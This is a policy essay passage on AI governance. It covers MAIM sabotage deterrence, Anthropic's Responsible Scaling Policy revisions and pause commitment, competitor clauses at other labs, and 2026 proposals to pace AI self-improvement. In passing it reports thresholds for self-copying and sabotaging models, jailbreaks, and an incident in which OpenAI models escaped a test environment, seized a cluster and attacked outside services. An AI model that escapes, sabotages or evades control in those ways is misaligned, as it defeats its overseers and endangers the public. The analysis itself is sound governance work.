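MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, so it needs weapons that can survive one, whereas under MAIM it threatens to attack a rival's AI project before it is finished, and the threat is useless after that. MAIM has more in common with Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which some historians think led Iraq to start a larger, secret weapons programme.

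How reliable does the sabotage have to be? Let v be the value of dominance to the state making the bid, m the chance that sabotage stops it, and k what the state loses if that happens. The bid is not worth making when

m × k > (1 − m) × v

If dominance is worth 100 to a state and sabotage would destroy only a data centre worth 10, sabotage has to work more than 91% of the time to deter the state. If the state also expects a war in which it would lose 500, a 17% chance is enough. Quiet sabotage is a weak deterrent against a very large prize unless it almost always works. The fear of war makes MAIM more effective but also more dangerous.

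### Observation, red lines and escalation

To deter a bid, a state has to notice it in time. The largest data centres are hard to hide, but as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, AI also advances through better algorithms and chips, which reduce the need for such large facilities. If the computing power needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a project that needs a million chips today would need about 12,000 in four years, and could probably fit in an ordinary building. They conclude that deterrence could slow AI down only temporarily.

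Any red line would also be hard to draw. Many projects fall between ordinary business, such as training a chatbot, and a bid for dominance, such as building a superintelligence to disarm a rival. Hendrycks and his co-authors are most concerned about projects in which AI takes over AI research and improves itself in a fast loop. That is a sensible place for a line, but frontier developers already use AI for a growing share of their research. A state that waited for full automation might act too late, but treating partial automation as the trigger would give it a reason to attack every leading developer today.

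False alarms make escalation more likely. Suppose a state checks ten data centres every month, and each check has a 1% chance of wrongly indicating a bid. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 70%. Most false alarms would presumably lead to further checks rather than an attack. But Rendall and colleagues note that people can't count AI capabilities as easily as planes or missiles, so the further checks might be inconclusive.

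Rendall and colleagues also doubt that either superpower would attack a nuclear-armed country over activity that looks harmless. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first test, and decided against it even though China could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues add, however, that a government might take the risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself, as Kennedy risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. As with NATO's nuclear threshold, uncertainty about when a state would attack can help deter a rival, but it can also lead the rival to miscalculate.

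*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposes MAIM, has answers to some of these objections. It proposes that states agree in advance on how sabotage would escalate, build data centres far from cities, distinguish acceptable projects from threatening ones, and perhaps allow inspections. It also argues that threatening sabotage costs less and is less likely to fail than trying to win a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept part of this comparison because a race could also cause a nuclear war, but they leave open which policy is riskier.

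These answers help, but most of them require rivals to cooperate before deterrence is stable. If America and China could agree on a red line and let inspectors into each other's data centres, they would already have much of an arms control treaty. The best argument for MAIM is probably that the threat of sabotage might help them reach such a treaty, but MAIM is much less convincing as a substitute for one.

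### Do the three parts fit together?

Nonproliferation can weaken deterrence. To keep models away from terrorists, a country has to improve its companies' security. But better security makes it harder for a rival to see what a project is doing and to sabotage it quietly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks, states could enforce MAIM only by threatening missile strikes.

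Keeping chips from terrorist groups threatens neither the United States nor China, but American export controls also aim to keep chips from China, whose leaders could reasonably see the controls as part of an attempt to gain a permanent lead.

Competitiveness creates the most direct conflict. Suppose the United States builds a data centre with a million chips to run services for hospitals and businesses. It could use the same chips to train a much more powerful model, and a satellite photograph would look the same in both cases. Building the centre may therefore invite sabotage, but not building it means giving up the economic strength that the strategy recommends.

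The three parts are compatible only if both countries can distinguish ordinary strength from a bid for dominance. Without an agreed way to do so, a country's rival in effect decides how competitive that country may become, because it chooses when to attack. Proposals to slow AI down while keeping a lead over China face a milder version of this problem, since a lead large enough to reassure the United States may alarm China.

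Official American language makes the distinction harder to draw. The White House's plan opens with Trump's statement that America must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". A Chinese official who believed in MAIM could take this to mean that the United States is making the bid for dominance that sabotage is supposed to prevent. For deterrence to work, an American government would have to publicly give up that aim, accept limits on its most advanced projects, and let China verify compliance.

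## Doctrines for developers: responsible scaling and the race to the top

Frontier developers face much the same pressure from rivals as states do, and several have published rules for when they would hold back. Most of these rules follow a doctrine called responsible scaling, under which a developer may build more capable models as long as its safeguards keep up. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, hoping to start a "race to the top" in which companies copy one another's safety practices because staff, customers and the public reward them.

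### How an if-then framework works

A safety framework consists mainly of if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model reaches a stated capability, then stated safeguards must be in place. Each commitment has five parts. In version 1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic filled them in like this:

1. A named danger. Anthropic was concerned with catastrophes that a model directly caused, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
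2. A capability threshold. A model crossed one threshold if access to it would substantially increase the risk of such a catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks. It crossed another if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.
3. A test. For the second threshold, Anthropic would set tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks.
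4. Required safeguards. Some protect the model from theft or escape, and others limit what users can do with it.
5. A consequence. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training or hold back the release.

Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL, after the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Its models in 2023 were at ASL-2. It described ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 largely undefined, and promised to define the ASL-4 tests before training any model that needed ASL-3.

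The tests had to flag a model before it became dangerous. Anthropic planned to run them after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. It also aimed for a sixfold margin between the point where the tests triggered and the point of danger. Suppose a model would become dangerous at 60 units of effective compute, so the tests trigger at 10. A model tested at 9 units would not trigger them, but it would at its next test, at 36 units, which is still well short of 60.

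A year later, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to provide this margin and could not confidently predict the margin. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and in version 2 it replaced the sixfold figure with a more general requirement.

The harder problem was deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic reported that by early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic had turned on the ASL-3 safeguards in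 May 2025 as a precaution, which was sensible when the safeguards were manageable. If the next safeguards would take years to build, a company with the same doubt would have to choose between a very burdensome precaution and none.

### The promise to pause, 2023 to 2025

In version 1 of its responsible scaling policy, Anthropic committed to pause whenever it could build more capable models but could not yet follow the safety procedures for them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement to the British government, the company called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of a policy it was adopting unilaterally.

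At first, Anthropic also said it would judge its models against a world without other companies' language models, so a rival's dangerous model would not make a dangerous model of Anthropic's acceptable. It might loosen its restrictions, in consultation with governments, only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

Version 2, in October 2024, greatly widened this exception from rogue states to ordinary competitors. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research centre GovAI, Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if any other developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If it lowered them, it would have to press the American government for regulation.

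Smaller changes followed. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) dropped the commitment to define each level's tests before reaching the level below, because dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic also removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It reasoned that the main danger at this level was many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safeguards) than from theft.

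Each of these reasons is plausible, but a company that narrows a standard in the month it has to comply will find it hard to prove that convenience was not also a reason.

### What version 3 removed and what it added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed the commitment to pause and the wording that implied it. It also stopped specifying safeguards for levels well beyond the company's current models. Security at level four of the five-level scale, which would make theft hard even for state-backed attackers, changed from a future obligation for Anthropic to a recommendation for the industry. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic kept every safeguard it already had.

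Under version 2.2, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling it out confidently was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold. The timing is consistent with its explanation that its thresholds had proved too vague to use, but also with the suspicion that it removed one it was about to cross. In its favour, Anthropic published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway.

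The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, the two lists look like this:

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Its advice to the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| AI that helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep the ASL-3 safeguards or improve them | Show that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
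| AI that can stand in for the rare experts needed to make new weapons of this kind | Extend these safeguards to more uses, and advise policymakers on the likeliest threats | Show the same for well-funded groups, probably with level-four security |
| AI with enough access and skill to sabotage important work, such as the training of later models | Report on what the models can do, how they behave and how the company monitors them | Show that AI won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
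| AI that automates AI research or dramatically speeds it up | Run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test models' alignment and publish the findings | Show that state-backed thieves, insiders (including the chief executive) and the AI itself are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

The middle column mostly lists activities, while the last column lists results. Anthropic can carry out every activity in the bottom row and still be unable to show that its AI is safe. It expects to achieve the recommended results for the known weapons and for sabotage, but for automated research it expects only to lead the industry in reducing risk. Anthropic is candid about this in the policy, since anyone comparing the columns can see how much caution it will promise by itself.

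In place of the pause, Anthropic added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, regular Risk Reports and some external review. The roadmap lists public goals, and the company grades itself on them but does not promise to stop if it misses them. One goal was to find jailbreaks for its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, with an automated system. The company had been only moderately confident of succeeding, so this was a real achievement. But Anthropic picks goals that it thinks it can reach, so its success rate is a poor guide to whether the goals are enough.

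Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. They cover its released models and the most worrying of the models that only its staff use, and must explain why the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic wants to go ahead partly because other companies' models would create much of the danger anyway, it must publish what it knows about how its safeguards compare with its competitors', and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If this argument plays a major role, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board and has no financial stake in the company, must approve the report.

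External review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and also leaves out information a reader would need to judge the risk. A report published in full needs no external review, however capable the model. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to ask for a review of any report, and it must approve the reviewers. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see almost everything and publish their findings.

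The definition of "highly capable" therefore matters a lot. In version 3.4, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. If a usual year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, doubling the speed means an 81-fold increase in a year (9 × 9).

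Anthropic added in July that the second test isn't met if AI speeds up research but something else, such as a chip shortage, slows it down by as much. It wants the threshold to cover runaway acceleration, not steady progress. But the compulsory review and both of Anthropic's duties to delay for safety apply only to highly capable models, so all three could stay inactive while AI did most of the company's research.

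### One careless rival is enough

Appendix A of the policy, on competitors, contains the two duties to delay. The first applies while Anthropic has a significant lead. The second applies when all its competitors at the same level can show that they have contained the risk but Anthropic has yet to match them. Anthropic makes a third, weaker commitment that applies to any model. If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

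The commitment applies only if all of Anthropic's competitors at the same level can prove that their AI is safe. If there are four such competitors, and each independently has a 70% chance of being able to prove this, the chance that all four can is only 24% (0.7⁴). In the other 76% of cases, at least one can't, so Anthropic has no duty to match those that can, however good their safeguards are.

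Williams and Freund point out that the starting position has also changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong future safeguards and could lower them if its rivals were careless. Now it starts with weaker ones and must strengthen them if its rivals are careful or it has a clear lead. The two arrangements would be equivalent if everybody knew what rivals were doing, but Anthropic expects that it often won't know. When the evidence is unclear, the strong safeguards that would have stayed in place under the old policy don't become compulsory under the new one.

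Anthropic remains free to be more careful than this. In version 3.1 it added that it could pause in other circumstances, which it described as a clarification. But a company can pause without a policy that says so, so outsiders learn little from the clarification about when Anthropic will.

### Karnofsky's defence

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite besides the argument that careless rivals would set the pace. Ambiguous test results made it hard to convince anyone else that the risk was high. American politics had turned against regulation. The highest levels might require security that no company could achieve alone. Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

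Holden Karnofsky, who led the redesign, gives a more personal defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks the original policy worked well when its goals were ambitious but achievable. Protecting models against jailbreaks took work from many departments with other priorities, including those running the product, handling customer complaints and managing partnerships. Because Anthropic had publicly declared the goal, anyone who obstructed it met resistance. Karnofsky doubts the company would have got as far without something very like the policy, though he isn't sure the result was worth all the effort.

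Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the ASL-4 thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet the ASL-4 goal of protecting them against state-backed attackers by then, short of a pause that might last for years. Staff assessing a model therefore knew that finding it had crossed a threshold would do the company enormous damage, and Karnofsky felt great pressure to conclude that it hadn't. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he didn't want it to keep working under that pressure. He also worries that the focus on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a model, drew effort away from ordinary security. This resembles the multitask problem, in which rewarding one task leads people to neglect another.

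This is the best argument for the change, because a threshold that triggers a ruinous penalty gives the people measuring it a motive to get the measurement wrong. But Anthropic could have kept the penalty and addressed this motive by letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic says no established organisations do this kind of review. Williams and Freund reply that committing to work with such organisations would help create them.

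Karnofsky also openly opposes a careful company slowing down alone. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would treat its pause as an opportunity, and the public would see a false alarm, because nobody could yet prove that the danger was high. In 2023 he helped the evaluation organisation METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, and METR's template included an escape clause. A company could keep scaling if others were creating unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of stopping them, but it had to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. He would now tone that language down. Some of it survives in the Risk Reports, where Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant risks even if it believes its own models add little to the total.

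Williams and Freund started out rather negative about version 3 and became more positive. They see three things that Anthropic could have done:

- It could have kept the promise and actually paused, which in its own view would have cost it the ability to do safety research.
- It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little risk.
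- It could drop the promise and explain why, which they think was the best choice.

They have a point, but the third option doesn't remove the temptation in the second. Anthropic can still justify going ahead by arguing that its models add little risk, although it now needs approval from its board and Trust to rely heavily on that argument. Williams and Freund also wish it had committed to more of the things it can do alone, such as setting a minimum number of staff for the roadmap's goals. They conclude that Anthropic will mostly be "grading its own homework".

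### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the rules later, but he accuses Anthropic of breaking promises people had relied on. Anthropic gained staff, goodwill and some relief from criticism because people believed it would stop if it had to.

Mowshowitz cites statements by Anthropic's own employees. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, replied that the conditions were very clear and quoted the commitment in bold type. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast. Mowshowitz sees a pattern, because many people had earlier understood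 from Anthropic that it would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, which it later did.

Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for this impression, but he describes the old commitments as "implied", which is too weak a word for version 1. Anthropic wrote that it committed to pause, and it advertised this to a government as the most notable part of the policy. The company could always revise the policy, but until it did, the commitment was still a promise that others could rely on.

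The escape clause in version 2 is a better defence, but it doesn't cover the whole change. It applied when a rival had passed a threshold first or was about to, on the assumption that Anthropic's own models would add only a small risk. Mowshowitz objects that version 3 allows Anthropic to be the first to cross a dangerous threshold. It does so when Anthropic's lead is too small to count as significant, or when Anthropic can't tell how close its rivals are. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details*, he advises reading the new policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

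Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic broke a promise, but Karnofsky may still be right that keeping it would have been worse. Breaking it also weakens the new policy, because Anthropic now asks people to trust its judgement soon after showing how much its published commitments can change. Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period at real cost. Anthropic paused general releases in November 2026, and Eadicicco reports that Amodei described the pause as costly. This at least partly meets Mowshowitz's condition.

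### Competitor clauses at other companies

Other developers face the same problem and have handled it in different ways. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly admit that it is making the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

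The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and says they would protect society only if all the relevant companies adopted them. It adds that whether Google DeepMind follows the framework may depend on whether others adopt something similar. It doesn't specify how many others would have to do so, how similar their safeguards would have to be, or whether Google DeepMind would announce a decision to do less.

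Meta's definition of danger includes a comparison with rivals. Under its 2025 Frontier AI Framework, a model reaches the highest risk level, at which Meta would stop development, only if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the listed catastrophic attacks. Once another company's unprotected model enables the same attack, Meta's model arguably no longer does so uniquely. Anthropic ruled out this comparison in 2023 by excluding other companies' language models from its baseline.

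Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10. A careful company has safeguards that score 5 and plans to reach 8, but a careless rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 2. In the careful company's position, OpenAI could go down to 3 if it met its other conditions. Google DeepMind's clause sets no minimum. Anthropic would stay at 5, because it has promised to maintain its existing safeguards against known biological and chemical weapons, but it might no longer have to reach 8. Meta could conclude that its model had not reached the highest level of risk.

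Anthropic and OpenAI therefore disclose the trade-off between caution and competition much more clearly than Google DeepMind and Meta do. Both specify what a rival would have to do, and both would have to explain themselves publicly. Google DeepMind discloses that its caution depends on its competitors but leaves all the details to a later decision. Meta's trade-off is the hardest to see because readers have to infer it from one adverb.

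The weakest rival still influences all four to some degree. OpenAI's rule that it must stay safer than the other developer is useful, but a company can be slightly safer than a reckless one and still not be very safe. Its condition about overall risk also becomes easier to meet as the world gets more dangerous. If ten companies each judge that weaker safeguards would add 0.2 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, each can call its contribution small, but together they add about 2 points.

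A better clause would tie a company's response to something other than the rival's standard. It could let the company release a less protected model only to defenders, such as hospital security teams, or only while the rival's model remained available. A company might reasonably need such an exception, because withholding a model from everyone does little good when attackers already have an equally dangerous one.

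### What the race to the top assumes

Competitor clauses deal with the possibility that careless rivals will lead a careful company to lower its standards, while the race to the top is a theory about how that company might raise theirs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei says it means showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to spread them. He insists that it does not mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

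Amodei's main example is hiring. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks each of them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

For this to work, outsiders have to be able to see the practice, and enough of them have to care about it to change where they work or what they buy. Rivals then have to copy the practice itself and not just its name. The reward also has to exceed the cost. If R is what a rival expects to gain in staff, sales and reputation by copying a practice, and C is what the practice costs, including any ground lost to competitors, the rival copies it when

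R > C

Suppose, with invented numbers, that adopting a safety practice would win a company five outstanding researchers a year, each worth $10 million to it, for a total of $50 million. The company will copy a filter for dangerous questions that costs $20 million, but not a three-month delay that costs $1 billion. The race to the top should therefore spread cheap safeguards much better than expensive ones, and it could fail to produce a pause even at a company sincerely committed to it.

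The rewards for caution also depend on the audience. Researchers who worry about catastrophe may reward a cautious company, while customers who want better software may reward a less cautious one. Anthropic has also had public shareholders since its stock market debut in November 2026, and they may care more about revenue. Mowshowitz adds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may praise a practice mainly to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much recruits care about it. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

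### How far good practice has spread

Safety frameworks spread. OpenAI published its first in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. By March 2026, 11 companies had followed Anthropic, according to Williams and Freund. Anthropic says some have also introduced filters for questions about biological weapons, similar to its own.

It is harder to show that the race to the top was responsible. The idea of such frameworks came largely from METR, then called ARC Evals, which pitched it to developers and advised Anthropic on its first version. In the autumn of 2023, before its AI safety summit, the British government was asking companies for similar policies. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments they would publish frameworks. Some would probably have done so without Anthropic. Its example may still have mattered, because it's easier to ask for a document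 once one company has produced one, but the dates alone don't distinguish its influence from METR's or the governments'.

The evidence from hiring is more direct, but it comes only from Amodei, who has a stake in the claim. He also hears much less about candidates who went elsewhere for higher pay or more computing power than about those who chose Anthropic. A researcher could test his claim by asking people who had offers from several companies why they chose the one they did, then checking whether the companies they rejected changed the practices these people mentioned.

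The laws in California, New York and the European Union drew on the frameworks mainly by requiring developers to have one and publish it. Karnofsky acknowledges that lawmakers have not come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards, or a pause in certain circumstances. He finds that they are much more willing to require what companies already do, and that they care enormously about not slowing the industry down. We would expect this pattern if good practices spread only while they place little burden on companies.

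The laws also don't make Anthropic follow its Responsible Scaling Policy, because it meets its legal duties mainly through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays a complaint from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that this document is weaker and places no binding limits on how Anthropic uses models internally. If rivals also separate their legal commitments from their safety policies, the race to the top could end with a modest legal minimum and a more ambitious policy that each company can change when it likes.

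Bad practice can spread the same way. Williams and Freund fear that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will follow it in weakening their commitments to pause, without adding anything like its Risk Reports. Karnofsky would like other companies to adopt policies similar to version 3, and hopes that outsiders will then compare the companies' reports and embarrass those that do poor work. As he says, how much this achieves will depend on how worried people are about AI.

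### The cost of leading

Amodei admits to a "real tension" in the strategy. A leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, but it also accelerates the field, because rivals that copy its safety practices also work faster to catch up with its models. Mowshowitz is harsher, writing that Anthropic induces others to race to superintelligence as well as to the top. He also considers its idea of the top woefully inadequate, so in his view the safety gains don't justify the acceleration.

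The bargain can be put into a formula. Let s be the fraction by which better practices reduce the industry's risk, and a the fraction by which the faster pace increases it. A leading company makes the world safer only if

(1 − s) × (1 + a) < 1

If a developer's example cuts the risk by a quarter, the faster pace it causes must raise the risk by less than a third for the overall risk to fall. For instance, better practices would lower a starting risk of 20% to 15%, and an increase of a third would return it to 20%. Nobody has measured either effect. The benefits are also easier to notice than the harm, because a rival's new safety framework is a public document, while the months the whole field lost can't be observed.

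Amodei believes that Anthropic's record supports the strategy. In a reply to Calvin, he listed several occasions when the company gave up revenue or part of its lead, including when it aggressively filtered biology questions, delayed its model Mythos, and refused to sell to companies based in China. These are good evidence that Anthropic will accept losses for the sake of caution, but they don't show how its rivals responded, which the formula depends on. Mowshowitz also thinks that other considerations forced the company's decision in several of these cases.

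People at Anthropic describe the need to lead in different ways. Among his criticisms, Calvin cites a comment from the company that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei writes in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. If Amodei is right, Anthropic could give up some of its lead to slow the field down and keep part of its influence, whereas the comment implies that every month of delay puts its whole strategy at risk. The race to the top doesn't specify how much of a lead is worth giving up.

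## Pacing the frontier

Under the race to the top, a leading company cannot slow down without losing ground to the companies behind it. In 2026 many people inside these companies took up a different doctrine, pacing, which means slowing, but not halting, the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. Between July and November, pacing went from an open letter to a legislative proposal, and Anthropic began to slow some of its own work.

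### The July letter

On 28 July, 1,224 employees of frontier developers published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for slowing down, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

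Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that people could sign the letter without thinking it was time for a slowdown or agreeing on how bad the danger was. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed although he doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary. His colleague Micah Carroll signed because he thinks the world may soon urgently want a slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development. They agreed on an action for different reasons, and Sunstein thought this kind of agreement was workable. But it will be harder to sustain once somebody has to decide when to use the tools.

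The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. According to a count based on LinkedIn's staff figures, 9.8% of staff signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google. Nobody knows how many of the others disagreed and how many never saw the letter.

The letter mentions gaining time to address "emerging risks", and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected to that phrase. He suspected that readers would think of models breaking out of test environments, while many signatories meant machines that could replace humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is deliberately ambiguous and defends the ambiguity as necessary to get so many signatures. That seems a reasonable compromise for a letter asking for research into tools, but a law would have to specify which risks it covers.

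### From three steps to five principles

Amodei went further in September and called for an immediate slowdown, because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and a group of OpenAI's models had got out of control in July. According to Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, the unreleased models broke out of a test environment, took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

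He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team from an outside body, such as METR, the same kind of access as its employees. The team checks whether the company follows its own safety practices, including during training, and reports incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
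3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause.

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all expressed support within two days. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Elon Musk of xAI wrote only "Dario is right," while Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to adopt evaluators with employee-level access.

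On 29 September the White House produced its own agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document, which President Trump called "morally binding". It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, denied the trade-off that pacing is supposed to manage, saying at the signing that "trust and innovation are not in conflict". Amodei also signed, but told reporters the accord was only "a start".

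His second essay, on 30 November, set out five principles for legislation. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, gives a detailed summary:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
2. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block both release and internal use.
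3. Every frontier company would have embedded evaluators, either officials or people from licensed private bodies.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. There would probably be narrow exceptions for safety work.
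5. An agency would set capability thresholds with matching safety and security requirements, and would block any model that passed a threshold without meeting them, even if it posed no imminent danger.

The fifth principle resembles the if-then commitments in developers' safety frameworks, except that an agency would apply it and a company could not rewrite it when a rival pulled ahead.

### What Anthropic paused

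Along with the essay, Amodei announced several restrictions on Anthropic itself. News reports tended to treat them as one pause, but they cover different activities:

- Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models. This restricts what the public gets next and doesn't withdraw the models it already sells.
- It has postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).
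- It has moved pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, of its next model from November to January. It will extend this delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then.
- It will wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to research future ones.

Anthropic can still use its existing models for research and can use a new one after two weeks. Amodei also said no safety incident had prompted the training delay.

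OpenAI has accepted evaluators with employee-level access. Rodriguez reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) that the company paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and do more tests after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. The testers said they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Altman has also said that OpenAI will delay its stock market listing until it can "make confident safety decisions". Google, Meta and xAI are at least morally bound by the accord.

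### Four things a developer could slow

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice. The word can refer to at least four things, and slowing one of them need not slow the others:

| What slows | Example | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | Anthropic's release pause | Training stronger models and using them internally |
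| Training | The delay to Anthropic's next model | Research into better training methods |
| AI-run research | The 14-day wait | Research by people and by older models |
| Total capability | A legal ceiling on how capable any model may be | Wider use of models below the ceiling |

Pausing public release can increase the danger that a company's private models get far ahead of anything the public can use. Fist and Khan worry that such a company might gain a large advantage in hacking or persuasion. If a company improved its internal models by 10% a month and released nothing for six months, they would be 77% better than its public ones. The delay would still protect people from customers misusing the new models, but not from misuse by the company or from a model that escaped during testing.

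A training delay has a similar gap. Researchers who spend the six weeks finding better methods could begin training a stronger model in January than they would have in November, and so recover some of the lost time.

A waiting period slows research more when each model is a bigger improvement on the last. Suppose a developer needs 60 days to produce a new generation with the help of its latest model, and that the previous model works half as fast. If the developer must wait 14 days before using the latest model, the older one does 7 days' worth of work in that time and the newer one does the remaining 53, so the generation takes 67 days. A 60-day wait would stretch it to 90 days and a 90-day wait to 105.

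So a 14-day wait achieves little at present speeds if generations take about this long. But if AI sped up research until a generation took only 10 days, the same wait would stretch it to 17 days, an increase of 70%. Amodei aptly compares the rule to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

Leicht instead sorts the mechanisms by how they work. Input limits restrict resources such as the computing power that companies use for research. Safety gates require a model to meet a standard before development continues. Speed limits allow only so much progress at a time. He recommends combining all three in sequence. Each has a weakness that another could partly offset. For instance, an input limit loses half its effect if better algorithms double what researchers can do with the same chips, but a safety gate would still apply to the model they produced.

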